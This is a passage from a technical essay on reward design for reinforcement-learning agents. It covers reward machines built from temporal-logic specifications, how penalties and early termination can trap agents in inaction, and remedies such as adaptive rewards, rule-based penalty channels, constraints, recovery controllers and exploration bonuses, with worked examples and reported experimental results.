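□¬lava ∧ ◇(key ∧ ◇(door ∧ ◇goal))

Over unlimited time, no episode can prove the first clause, because the agent could still step into lava later. A designer can either apply the formula to finite episodes only or rewrite it with "until":

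¬lava U (key ∧ (¬lava U (door ∧ (¬lava U goal))))

This version requires the agent to avoid lava only until it reaches the goal, so a finite episode is enough to show that the agent met the requirement. Logicians call such formulas co-safe.

Signal temporal logic (STL) works with measured quantities and time intervals, as in "within 20 steps, the distance to the key falls below 1". It also defines robustness, the margin by which a signal satisfies a formula. If an agent must stay more than 1 metre from lava and is 3 metres away, the robustness is 2. When two conditions are joined by "and", the robustness of the whole formula is the lower of the two values.

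Camacho, Toro Icarte and colleagues, in *LTL and Beyond*, translate formulas into rewards in two steps. A program first turns the formula into a finite automaton that accepts exactly the histories that satisfy the formula. It then attaches a reward to every transition into an accepting state, which makes the automaton a reward machine. For the example, the machine looks like this:

| Machine state | Event | Next state | Reward |
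|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Key | Has key | 0 |
| Has key | Door | Door open | 0 |
| Door open | Goal | Done | 1 |
| Any of these three | Lava | Failed | 0 |
| Any of these three | Anything else | No change | 0 |

"Done" and "Failed" end the episode. Camacho and colleagues prove that the machine and the formula give the same reward for every history, so the translation doesn't make the reward less sparse. If every miss in the running example is a step into lava, the expected return from trying is still only 0.008.

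### What the machine adds

The agent can observe the machine's state, so it doesn't have to remember which subgoals it has reached, and this removes the sparsity that comes from missing memory. The designer can also attach a reward to each transition, such as the milestone bonus of 0.37 that made trying worthwhile in the running example. This machine never returns from "Has key" to "Start", so an agent that drops the key and picks it up again earns no extra reward.

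Some methods also use the machine to learn more from each step. Camacho and colleagues use Q-learning for reward machines (QRM), which keeps separate action values for each machine state. After every step, QRM works out what that step would have earned in each of the other machine states and updates all the values. So an agent that walks into lava before finding the key also learns to avoid lava after finding it. PPO can't learn this way because it needs data from its current policy. Kwon, ElSayed-Aly and Feng therefore couldn't include QRM in their tests with PPO in *Adaptive Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning*.

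The machine can also supply a potential for reward shaping. Camacho and colleagues calculate it by value iteration, as if the agent could choose which event happens next. All values start at 0, and the program repeats this update for every machine state u until nothing changes:

v(u) = the highest r + γv(u′) over all transitions from u

Here r is the transition's reward and u′ the state it leads to. With γ = 0.9, the values are 0.81 at the start, 0.9 with the key, 1 with the door open, and 0 in both final states. Camacho and colleagues use the negative of these values as the potential. If each event takes one step, the shaping adds these amounts to the reward:

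| Event | At the start | With the key | With the door open |
|---|---|---|---|
| No progress | +0.081 | +0.09 | +0.1 |
| Next subgoal | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| Lava | +0.81 | +0.9 | +1 |

Stepping into lava at the start thus gives ten times as much immediate reward as waiting. This doesn't change the best policy, because the rewards for waiting forever also add up to 0.81. But a learner whose value estimates are still near zero responds only to the immediate difference. With the more usual sign, where the potential rises towards the goal, stepping into lava at the start gives a reward of −0.81, which acts as a penalty for early termination until the critic has learned the values.

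Both versions give "Done" and "Failed" a potential of 0, as the proof for potential-based shaping requires. They can therefore help a critic early on, like other potential-based shaping, but they won't remove the effect of a penalty for lava.

Camacho and colleagues tested only Q-learning methods. They did 30 runs in each of three environments, with a reward of 1 for completing a task. Shaping sped up QRM in two grid worlds, where the program stored action values in a table. It didn't help in a continuous environment with moving balls, where a neural network estimated the values.

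### Do reward machines help agents that start with no signal?

*On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé, 2026) tested PPO on a MiniGrid task in which the agent picks up a key and then opens a door. On each grid size, five agents trained with a reward machine and five without one. The last column is inferred from the averages and their spread, which are consistent with each run either learning the task well or earning nothing.

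| Grid size | Mean reward with machine | Mean reward without | Successful runs without machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.95 | 0.18 | 1 of 5 |
| 7 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 5 of 5 |
| 8 | 0.96 | 0.77 | 4 of 5 |
| 9 | 0.98 | 0.78 | 4 of 5 |
| 10 | 0.97 | 0.77 | 4 of 5 |
| 11 | 0.98 | 0.39 | 2 of 5 |
| 12 | 0.98 | 0.20 | 1 of 5 |

The machine clearly helped on the largest grids. The poor result without it on the smallest grid is harder to explain, but small grids also have a shorter time limit, and chance can strongly affect the results of only five runs.

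A language model can also write the machine. In *ARM-FM* (Creus Castanver, Mohamed and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o receives a description and an image of the task and writes the machine, a short instruction for each state, and Python code that detects the events. A second model criticizes the draft, and a person can correct it. The agent observes a numerical representation of the current instruction, so it can reuse what it learned for "pick up a blue key" when the next task involves a red one.

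DQN agents with the machines earned near-perfect rewards on three difficult MiniGrid tasks. Every baseline failed on these tasks, including a baseline with an exploration bonus. One of the tasks was BlockedUnlockPickup, where no shaping reward tested by Wang and colleagues brought PPO above 1%. The learning algorithms and training set-ups differ, so the comparison doesn't show that machines are better than other progress rewards. Creus Castanver and colleagues also used PPO in a Minecraft-like world, where the agent has to gather wood, stone and iron before it can mine a diamond. Agents with a machine consistently completed the sequence, while agents rewarded only for the diamond made little progress.

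*ARM-FM* also tests the machine's rewards separately from the information about its state, training one agent on up to ten tasks at once. With only the instructions, performance dropped quickly as the number of tasks grew. With only the rewards, the agent learned something but couldn't tell which subgoal was next. It performed well on all ten tasks only with both. All the comparisons in the paper use three random seeds.

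These studies are good evidence that a machine can supply a missing signal. But the baselines in the key-and-door and diamond tasks failed even though there was no penalty, so the results don't show whether a machine can overcome a misleading signal.

### The failure state can bring the penalty back

A step into lava violates the safety clause and sends the machine to "Failed". The effect on learning depends on the reward the designer attaches to the clause. The table compares several choices in the running example, again assuming that waiting lasts 100 steps and trying lasts 12.4 on average.

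| Reward for the safety clause | Return from waiting | Return from trying | Advantage of trying over waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.008 | +0.008 |
| −0.1 for lava | 0 | −0.091 | −0.091 |
| −1 for lava | 0 | −0.984 | −0.984 |
| +0.1 for an episode without lava | 0.1 | 0.009 | −0.091 |
| +0.01 for each step without lava | 1.0 | 0.122 | −0.878 |

A reward of 0.1 for staying safe has the same effect as a penalty of 0.1 for lava, even though no number in the specification is negative. A designer can easily write such a reward, because the framework of Camacho and colleagues accepts several formulas, each with its own reward. It gives that reward at every step where the history so far satisfies the formula. If "never lava" is a separate formula, the agent therefore receives a reward for each step it waits, as in the last row. Joining the clauses with "and" avoids this, because the agent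 then gets no reward for safety alone.

If the designer adds a positive reward for each step, termination bias can make ending the episode on failure act as a penalty too.

*Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) follows earlier work in giving a reward of 1 for success and −1 for a dead end. In the running example, trying would then need a success rate of at least 50% to avoid a negative expected reward. The paper's shaping can raise this threshold further. It sets the potential of a machine state to the number of states minus the length of the shortest path to success. No path leads from a dead end to success, so the paper replaces the infinite distance with a large number, which gives the dead end a low potential.

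The machine for key, door and goal has five states, so the potential is 2 at the start and 5 at the end of a successful episode. If the large number is 100, the potential after a failure is −95. Without discounting, the shaping as written adds 3 for a success and subtracts 97 for a failure. With the original rewards of 1 and −1, a success returns 4 and a failure −98, so trying beats waiting only if more than 96% of attempts succeed. Setting the potential to zero wherever an episode ends would remove this extra penalty.

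Parac and colleagues nonetheless trained PPO successfully, with and without shaping, on a task with such dead ends, in which the agent fetches coffee and takes it to an office without touching a decoration. A penalty for failure therefore doesn't always prevent learning. The most likely explanation is that success wasn't rare, since the task has only two subgoals and the agent had 500 steps on a grid of 108 squares.

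### A penalty for making no progress

The machine also makes it easy to penalize every step without progress. Kwon and colleagues calculate the effect in a small grid world. The agent should collect an orange flag and a blue flag, in either order, and avoid a yellow flag, which ends the episode if touched. Each automaton state has a distance from success, which is 2 at the start, 1 when the agent has one of the two flags, 0 when it has both, and 15 after it touches the yellow flag.

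The progression reward gives the agent credit for reducing this distance. The hybrid reward gives 90% of that credit and subtracts 10% of the current distance at each step without progress. The table below shows the returns with γ = 0.9. Its last row applies the same formulas to an agent that never leaves the automaton's starting state.

| Behaviour | Progression reward | Hybrid reward |
|---|---|---|
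| Collect one flag in 10 steps, then make no progress until step 25 | 0.39 | −1.15 |
| Collect both flags in 20 steps | 0.34 | −1.33 |
| Touch the yellow flag in 5 steps | 0 | −0.69 |
| Make no progress for 25 steps | 0 | −1.86 |

Under the hybrid reward, deliberate failure has the highest return because it ends the penalties soonest. This is the termination bias described earlier, occurring here in a reward derived from a formula. If the episode continued after the yellow flag, the large distance would add a penalty of 1.5 per step and the return would fall to about −8.5.

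The example is a calculation for fixed policies, so it shows which behaviour each reward favours but not what an agent would learn. A direct test would train the same agent on the same task twice, once with a specification-derived reward and once with a penalty-shaped one. No experiment in this section does this.

### Raising the reward where the agent gets stuck

The progression reward also has a flaw in this example, because collecting one flag gives a slightly higher return than collecting both. The route to both flags takes longer to reach its first reward, so that reward is discounted more.

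Kwon and colleagues address this by changing the reward during training. After a set number of episodes, a program checks the success rate. If the rate is too low, the program finds the automaton state closest to success that the current policy reaches, then adds a number θ to the distance of that state and all others at least as far from success. This raises the reward for the next bit of progress by θ.

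With θ = 100, an agent stuck after one flag can now earn 101 for the second. Under the progression reward, the return from collecting both flags rises from 0.34 to 13.85, while stopping after one still returns 0.39. The adaptive hybrid reward also divides the penalty's weight by θ, but the distances have grown, so the penalty per step falls only from 0.2 to 0.102 at the start and hardly changes after one flag. Most of the effect of the first update therefore comes from the larger reward for progress.

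Updating the reward this way suits the inaction trap well. If the agent in the running example stops trying, it stays in the starting state, so the next update raises the reward for the first subgoal. Kwon and colleagues require θ > 1, and a bonus of 0.46 already makes trying better than waiting. If the agent then learns to stop after the first subgoal, the following update raises the reward for the second.

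The agent still has to reach a subgoal to discover that the reward for it has gone up. If the agent tries for the first subgoal in only one episode in 1,000, it reaches it about once in 5,000 episodes. Frequent updates therefore matter more than they would for an agent that keeps exploring.

Kwon and colleagues prove that, if θ is large enough, a finite number of updates produces a reward whose best policy gets as far through the task as possible. Like the proofs about shaping, this proof doesn't guarantee that the agent will find that policy.

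They ran ten trials per method in four environments: an office grid, a taxi grid, a continuous world with coloured balls, and the simulated running robot HalfCheetah. Each environment had a deterministic version, a noisy version, and one in which some subgoals were impossible. Agents generally learned faster and succeeded more often with the adaptive rewards than with QRM and related methods with potential-based shaping. The advantage was clearest when the task was impossible to finish, because the agents were still rewarded for the subgoals they could reach. The main exception was the noisy office grid, where QRM did better.

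Most of these experiments used value-based methods. Only the HalfCheetah experiments used PPO, and there a simple reward of 1 for each step towards success worked about as well as the adaptive rewards. Kwon and colleagues suggest that this is because the robot's subgoals are evenly spaced. The support for using adaptive rewards with policy-gradient methods therefore comes mainly from the calculations. Kwon and colleagues also advise keeping per-step penalties very small, around 0.001 or 0.0001, so that they don't outweigh the rewards for progress.

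### Ending episodes in which the agent is stuck

A specification can also describe inaction and end the episode when it occurs. Gómez Ruiz and colleagues tried this with a cart that balances a pole. The cart has to visit region A on the left, then move to region B on the right and stay there. The agent gets a reward of 1 per step at first, 2 per step after reaching A and 10 per step in B. If the pole falls, the episode ends.

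Some PPO agents learned to go to A and stay on the left. With the experiment's discount factor of 0.99, and ignoring the 500-step limit, staying there gives a discounted return of about 200, while staying in B gives about 1,000. Even ignoring travel time, heading for B gives a higher expected return only if the agent arrives with the pole upright more than about one time in five. The reward contains no explicit penalty for a fall, but the agent loses all future reward if the pole falls. An unskilled agent may therefore do better by staying where it is.

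Gómez Ruiz and colleagues added a second reward machine that ends the episode if the cart stays on the left for 300 consecutive steps, starting between steps 100 and 200. Over 10 training runs, agents without this rule sometimes stayed at a total reward of about 800, while all 10 runs with it eventually reached about 3,000.

The rule cannot end an episode before step 400, so an agent that stays near A loses at most about 200 points of total reward. But PPO also treats the end as a terminal state. If the critic had valued staying near A at 200, that estimate is now far too high, and the actions that kept the cart there get negative advantages. The rule therefore acts as an early-termination penalty on inaction rather than on attempts.

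Ending an episode has this effect only if the agent was earning something by staying. In the running example, waiting returns 0, and ending the episode early would still return 0. The designer would have to add a deadline to the specification, such as "reach the key within 20 steps", so that waiting also leads to "Failed". If every entry into "Failed" carries a penalty of 0.1, waiting incurs the same penalty as a miss, and trying is better than waiting by 0.0088, as calculated earlier. The later subgoals need deadlines too, or the agent could pick up the key and then wait.

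The designer also has to know in advance what being stuck looks like. The rule in the cart-pole experiment fits one bad policy, and an agent that got stuck on the right would not trigger it. The results are encouraging, but they come from one task and 10 runs.

Gómez Ruiz and colleagues also trained agents to drive on a simulated highway, with penalties for behaviour such as staying out of the right lane for 10 steps. Performance improved with every penalty value they tried. Unlike in the running example, the agent could avoid the penalty by changing lanes and still drive well.

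### Errors in detecting subgoals

A reward machine is only as reliable as the program that detects its events. In an example from Parac and colleagues, a coffee sensor is right 99% of the time, whether or not coffee is present. Coffee is on only two of the grid's 108 squares, so most squares can produce only false alarms. When the sensor reports coffee, there is only a 65% chance that coffee is there.

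They therefore give PPO a probability for each of the machine's states instead of a single current state. This makes small errors less harmful, but the shaping described above can still magnify them. If the potential after a failure is −95, a 1% probability of having failed lowers the potential at the start by about 1, as much as a whole subgoal is worth.

Their method also learns the machine itself from past episodes. It solved most of the tasks with sensor reports that were 80% reliable, while a method that ignored sensor errors did much worse. At that reliability, the agents learned to visit up to three locations in order. Performance began to fall with four locations and dropped sharply with five, because episodes without a detection error become exponentially rarer as the sequence gets longer.

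Learning a machine this way requires successful episodes. An agent caught in the inaction trap produces almost none, so the method would have few examples of the correct sequence to learn from. A machine written in advance doesn't have this problem.

### The effort of writing a specification

Small mistakes in a formula can change what the agent is rewarded for. In the coffee task of Camacho and colleagues, the formula must say that the agent should get coffee, take it to the office and avoid decorations. It also needs a clause to stop the agent from collecting the reward a second time by being in the office again.

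The automaton can also become very large. In the worst case, the number of states grows doubly exponentially with the length of the formula, although Camacho and colleagues note that the available translation tools work well in practice. Ordered tasks need relatively few states. For ten subgoals in a fixed order, the automaton needs 11 states to track progress, plus one for failure. If the agent can reach the subgoals in any order, the automaton needs a state for each possible set of completed subgoals, or 1,024 in total.

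*Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Unordered Tasks* (Levina, Pappas and colleagues, 2025) lets the designer specify how many subgoals remain instead of listing every combination. A program then expands this specification into a full machine. Because the expanded machine still grows exponentially, the paper also splits the task into subtasks that a special form of Q-learning can learn independently. This approach doesn't carry over directly to PPO or GRPO.

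### Specifications without a time limit

Some formulas create a problem that no reward design can solve. Suppose an agent has to avoid lava forever, and it has stood in one place for 10,000 steps without touching any. Those steps show, with 95% confidence, only that the chance of touching lava there is below about 0.03% per step. At 0.03%, the agent would have a 97% chance of avoiding lava for 100 steps but would almost certainly touch it eventually, whereas it would never touch lava if the true chance were zero.

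Much the same data could therefore come from a policy that satisfies the formula with probability 1 or from one that satisfies it with probability 0. More steps narrow the range of plausible per-step chances of lava but never rule out every positive value, so no finite amount of experience can guarantee a good policy for this objective in every environment. A time limit, which tasks such as DoorKey already have, removes the difficulty because a very small chance of lava per step then has only a small effect on the probability of satisfying the formula.

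## Can a penalty be kept without stopping learning?

Removing the penalty would end the inaction trap, but a designer can't always do that. An agent that makes phone calls for a customer shouldn't ring someone who has asked not to be called, even if the call would settle the matter. The agent can't learn this rule from a reward for the outcome, because breaking the rule often makes success more likely. Bad moves are also often easier to detect than progress, since a program can check the time of a call but can hardly tell whether a negotiation is going well. Li and Shi's method, RLVP (July 2026), is based on this difference.

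### Separate channels for outcome and conduct

RLVP adds a second reward channel to GRPO. After each action, a fixed program checks the action against a list of rules. A violation, such as changing a file without reading it first, receives a penalty of λ, and an action that fulfils a requirement receives a reward of β. RLVP assigns these amounts to that action's tokens, normalizes them separately from the outcome reward, and then combines the two. Training also includes a few scripted demonstrations of correct conduct. The rules are outcome-neutral, meaning the agent can solve the task whether or not it follows them.

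Penalizing an avoidable violation is less dangerous than penalizing failure. Suppose the agent in the running example receives no penalty for a miss but breaks a rule in half of its tries, with a penalty of 0.1 each time. The expected return from trying is 0.008 − 0.05 = −0.042, so the policy gradient still lowers the probability of trying. But the agent can learn to follow the rule without completing the task. If compliance has its own logistic parameter, its gradient starts at 0.0125, slightly larger in magnitude than the gradient on willingness (−0.0105). With exact gradients, tries fall to about one episode in five before compliance improves enough to make the expected return from trying positive, compared with one in 45 when the same penalty applied to misses. A reward of 0.1 for each try that follows the rule would prevent this drop, because it cancels the average penalty and brings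 the expected return back to 0.008.

Li and Shi first tested the method on simulated system-administration and customer-service tasks, using models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. Models trained only on the outcome learned to solve the tasks but broke the rules in nearly every episode. With the second channel, violations fell to near zero and success stayed high. Li and Shi then ran a more realistic test on TerminalBench, where a model uses real shell commands and the program penalizes destructive ones, such as dropping a database. The table shows averages over five training runs of a 4-billion-parameter model.

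| Measure | RLVP | Outcome reward only |
|---|---|---|
| Task success | 9.7% | 12.2% |
| Violations per episode | 0.66 | 3.71 |
| Productive actions per episode | about 13 | about 4 |

The model clearly hadn't stopped acting, and the drop in violations is much larger than the variation between runs. The effect on success is far less certain. With five runs each, the data are consistent with anything from a gain of about 7 percentage points to the loss of nearly all successes. Li and Shi acknowledge that they still need to test the method on a model that succeeds often.

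Li works at Pine AI, whose assistant makes phone calls and handles customer service, so the method recommended in the paper suits the company's business. None of the experiments involved real calls. According to the acknowledgements, a coding agent did the planning, programming, experiments and writing under the two researchers' direction.

### Four rules for designing a penalty

Li and Shi draw four rules from their experiments:

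1. Penalize specific actions that a program can check, never a lack of progress.
2. Keep the reward for the outcome, and never train on a penalty alone.
3. Pair each penalty with a credit for the corresponding correct action.
4. Make sure the agent can find the correct action early in training, and check it with a fixed rule instead of a learned judge.

The evidence for the second rule comes from the theorem-proving experiment, in which a penalty alone drove success to practically zero in all three runs. Three signals without a penalty kept the model learning in every run: a credit for any valid step, a credit for progress, and a credit for progress that depended on the final outcome. But none of the five signals combined the penalty with only a reward for finished proofs, so the experiment doesn't show that adding an outcome reward to a penalty is enough. In the running example, the agent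 stops trying even though it has such a reward.

A test on airline customer service supports this caution. General rules, such as confirming before a risky operation, led the model to avoid risky operations within a few iterations, apparently with the outcome reward still in place. Rules taken from the airline's own procedures, such as looking up a reservation before changing it, didn't cause this collapse, but Li and Shi also phased those rules out early, which may also have helped. Neither set of rules did better on average than the outcome reward alone.

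Credits can keep an agent active even if it never succeeds. In a software-repair test, a model with 8 billion parameters solved almost no tasks. When trained on the outcome alone, it took about 1.5 productive actions per episode throughout training. With penalties and credits, this rose to 6.5 in one run and 11.4 in the other. Part of the increase is because the credits reward exactly these actions. The model still didn't repair the software, but the penalties evidently didn't make it passive.

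The fourth rule matters most when the agent never finds the right action on its own. In the access-file task, where every method based on reward alone had failed, a single demonstration raised success on new cases to 100%. Li and Shi also compared a fixed rule with a copy of the model acting as judge. The judge caught every violation the rule caught, but about 6% of its alarms were false. Training with the judge produced no successes in three runs, while training with the fixed rule produced an average success rate of 33%.

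The first rule is too broad. In the running example, a miss is a specific action that a program can check, yet penalizing it causes the trap. A penalty for every unsuccessful episode punishes a lack of progress but is harmless. The rule holds where the agent can avoid the penalty by taking fewer steps or by ending the episode without a penalty. A designer should therefore compare the total penalty for doing nothing with the total penalty for a clumsy attempt.

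### Penalizing repetition

The household experiment in which a penalty improved PPO's exploration used a design that passes this comparison. *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* penalizes every step whose observation has already appeared in the same episode. In ALFWorld, any action whose preconditions aren't met returns the message "Nothing happens." The first such mistake in an episode isn't penalized because the message is new, but every later one is. The agent can therefore test what is possible, but it is penalized for ignoring the result.

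An agent that stands still sees the same observation again, so waiting also incurs the penalty. The agent can't avoid the penalty by failing early either, because unsuccessful episodes run to the step limit. In a task where a mistake ends the episode, the same penalty could encourage the agent to fail early.

A penalty of 1/100 of the success reward made no difference, 1/40 helped and 1/10 destabilized training. Over a 50-step episode, these penalties total at most 0.5, 1.25 and 5 times the success reward. The table compares agents trained with and without the 1/40 penalty after 100 training steps.

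| Measure | No penalty | Penalty of 1/40 |
|---|---|---|
| Success in familiar scenes | 39.1% | 57.8% |
| Success in unfamiliar scenes | 34.4% | 52.3% |
| Repeated observations, familiar scenes | 59.3% | 37.0% |
| Violations after the first, per familiar episode | 9.9 | 4.7 |

Each setting had only one training run, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. The penalty would also be a poor fit for tasks that require the agent to retrace its steps.

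### Delaying or capping the penalty

A designer can also leave the penalty out until the agent succeeds often enough for trying to be worthwhile despite it. In the running example, a penalty of 0.1 requires a success rate of at least 9.1%. Adding the penalty at the first success would be too early, because that success comes after about 125 tries on average, when the rate is still close to 0.8%. With exact gradients and no penalty, the agent reaches 9.1% after roughly 130 updates and by then tries in two-thirds of its episodes, so the penalty can be added at that point.

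A gradual schedule could set the penalty to half the current odds of success, p/(2(1 − p)), where p is the success rate. The expected return from trying is then p/2, which is always positive. The penalty starts at 0.004 and reaches 0.5 when the agent succeeds half the time. With GRPO, the penalty must start later, because normalization magnifies even a small penalty in groups without a success. At a success rate of 9.1%, nearly half of all groups of eight tries contain no success.

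These schedules are calculated, and none of the experiments covered here tests them. They also let the agent practise the unwanted behaviour in the meantime, which may be unacceptable on a real robot or with real customers. Li and Shi did the reverse, phasing out the penalties and credits once the model reliably followed the rules. On a chain of file operations, keeping them led to long, overcautious episodes and lower final success. Phasing them out can improve a policy that already works, but it comes too late for an agent that has stopped attempting the task.

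Another option is to limit how many penalties an episode can contain. Iavorskaia, Dietz and colleagues (2026) did this in *Res-HIL* while training a real robot arm to insert pegs and route cables. A person takes over when the arm is about to fail, and the program penalizes the last few actions before the takeover, the final one most heavily. Only the first K takeovers in an episode lead to penalties, so that the penalties can't outweigh the reward for success.

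In MysteryPath, an agent that falls 40 times needs a success rate of 31% to break even. Penalizing only the first three falls would lower that to 2.3%, but the agent would then have no direct reason to avoid a fourth. Capping the number of penalties also does nothing in the running example, where the first miss ends the episode.

Iavorskaia and colleagues found in an ablation that the penalties made training substantially more efficient, but they tested the penalties as a whole, not the cap separately. Their method also has protections against the trap that PPO lacks. It starts from a policy that imitates 20 demonstrations, and half of each training batch comes from demonstrations and human corrections, so the agent keeps learning from correct behaviour even if its own attempts become rarer.

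### Constraints and recovery

In constrained optimization, the designer sets a limit on the expected cost per episode, d, and an algorithm finds the penalty that enforces it. PPO-Lagrangian subtracts the cost, multiplied by a number μ, from the reward. It adjusts μ, the Lagrange multiplier, during training:

μ ← max(0, μ + η(C − d))

Here C is the measured cost per episode and η is a step size. The multiplier rises while the cost is above the limit and falls while it is below.

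This can recreate the stall. If each miss in the running example counts as 1 toward the limit, an agent that tries half the time averages 0.496 per episode. With a limit of 0.05, μ rises until the agent tries in only about 5% of its episodes. Then μ starts to fall, and trying becomes worthwhile again once μ is below 0.0081, the odds of success. The agent may drop below 5% for a while, but it can settle near that rate and keep practising a tenth as often as it did originally. A limit of zero removes this protection, because μ keeps rising as long as the agent misses at all.

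A recovery controller instead prevents mistakes from ending the episode. *SafeExplorer* (Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues, 2026) trained simulated walking robots with PPO and a separate controller that had already learned to stand upright. This controller takes over when the robot leaves a safe region and hands back control once the robot is steady. A successful rescue incurs no penalty, but its steps earn no task reward. A fall still triggers a one-time failure term in the reward.

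In the running example, suppose a controller rescues a share s of all misses and lets the agent attempt the same subgoal again. Ignoring the time limit, the agent gets past each subgoal with probability q/(1 − (1 − q)s). For q = 0.2 and s = 0.9, this probability is 0.71, so 36% of tries succeed. With a penalty of 0.1 for misses that the controller can't rescue, trying has an expected return of +0.30. The expected return is zero when the controller rescues about 70% of misses.

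Daneshmand and colleagues compared several methods on Ant, the four-legged robot, with ten runs each. Constrained policy optimization (CPO), like PPO-Lagrangian, had a limit of 0.05 falls per episode. Two other methods used the same recovery controller but trained the policy as if it had chosen its own actions during rescues, and one of these added a fixed penalty of 1.

| Method | Final reward | Falls during training |
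|---|---|---|
| PPO | 259 | 37,600 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 1,530 | 3,586 |
| CPO | 1,153 | 838 |
| Recovery controller, no penalty | 76 | 51,987 |
| Recovery controller, fixed penalty | 70 | 55,202 |
| SafeExplorer | 2,698 | 866 |

The constraints didn't stall learning on Ant, where both constrained methods earned far more reward than PPO, though they also had the advantage of normalized observations and rewards. On Go1, a more complex four-legged robot, CPO failed to prevent falls, averaging 0.96 per episode. Both robots earn reward for movement from the start, so the comparison doesn't test whether a multiplier stalls learning when successes are rare.

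The fixed penalty made almost no difference to the methods with a recovery controller, and both methods failed on Ant. SafeExplorer updates the policy only on actions the policy chose itself, and trains it to imitate the controller only in rescues that succeeded. On Ant, all ten runs reached the success threshold with this selective imitation, compared with at most two of ten without it. The controller rescued between 70% and 91% of cases there, so the policy also had to learn to avoid situations that needed rescue.

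The designer needs a good controller to begin with. On Ant, PPO had 43 times as many falls as SafeExplorer, but only twice as many once Daneshmand and colleagues counted the falls from training the controller. On another simulated robot, poor controllers roughly tripled PPO's falls and prevented it from learning the task.

### Accepting a heuristic reward only if the task benefits

An earlier approach puts the constraint on task performance. At NeurIPS 2024, a machine-learning conference, Lee, Hong and Agrawal, in *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint*, presented Heuristic-Enhanced Policy Optimization (HEPO). It trains two policies on shared data. One, π_H, learns only from the designer's heuristic rewards, which may include penalties. The other, π, solves

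maximize J(π) + H(π), subject to J(π) ≥ J(π_H)

where J is the task return and H the heuristic return. If π does worse on the task than π_H, a multiplier α raises the weight of the task reward to 1 + α.

On 29 simulated robot tasks, HEPO had a normalized score of 1.13, against 0.98 for PPO with the heuristic rewards alone and 0.17 for PPO with the task reward alone. Lee and colleagues asked 12 graduate students to write rewards for a robot arm that opens a cabinet. HEPO did significantly better than ordinary PPO with the rewards from nine of the 12 students. It seemed less affected by badly weighted terms, such as a penalty on the arm's actions that was much smaller than in the original reward.

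HEPO wouldn't help in the running example. A policy trained only on the penalty learns to wait, so J(π_H) is 0. Waiting then satisfies the constraint, so α doesn't rise. An older method by some of the same researchers, Extrinsic-Intrinsic Policy Optimization, compares π with a policy trained on the task reward alone. That policy would keep trying, so α would rise if π stopped. But the weight 1 + α must exceed 12.4 before trying has a higher expected total reward than waiting. If the difference in return stayed at its early maximum of 0.004 and the step size were 1, reaching that weight would take nearly 3,000 updates.

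Lee and colleagues found that the older method, which uses the task-only policy as the reference, gave notably worse results on robots, where that policy often learned very little. The best reference therefore depends on whether the heuristic reward usually helps or misleads.

### How large an exploration bonus must be

Exploration bonuses leave the penalty in place and reward the agent for reaching new states. In the running example, trying has an expected return of −0.0912, so a bonus of more than 0.0912 per attempt makes trying better than waiting. This threshold is below the nominal penalty of 0.1 because a few attempts succeed. The bonus for trying must exceed any bonus for waiting by the same amount, so if the agent can collect 0.05 by wandering around a safe area, the bonus for an attempt must be more than 0.1412.

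A smaller bonus may still work, because the agent only has to keep trying long enough to learn the subgoals. With a flat bonus of 0.05 per attempt, the first updates discourage trying. But with exact gradients, attempts fall only to about one episode in four before they recover, compared with one in 45 without the bonus.

A bonus paid at each step can be even smaller and still offset the penalty, because it adds up over the attempt. In the version with a step count, attempts last 12.4 steps on average, so a bonus of 0.0074 per step is enough to offset a penalty of 0.1 per miss if every step reaches a new state. NovelD's average bonus per step in MysteryPath was likewise smaller than the penalty for a fall.

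The bonus also has to last until the agent can do without it, which takes roughly 120 updates with a flat bonus of 0.1 per attempt. At 100 episodes per update, the agent passes the first subgoal more than 1,000 times in that period. A bonus divided by the square root of the total number of past visits would by then have fallen to about 3% of its original size. E3B's bonus doesn't fade in this way because it compares observations only within the current episode, but the designer may have to phase it out once the success rate is safely above 9.1%.
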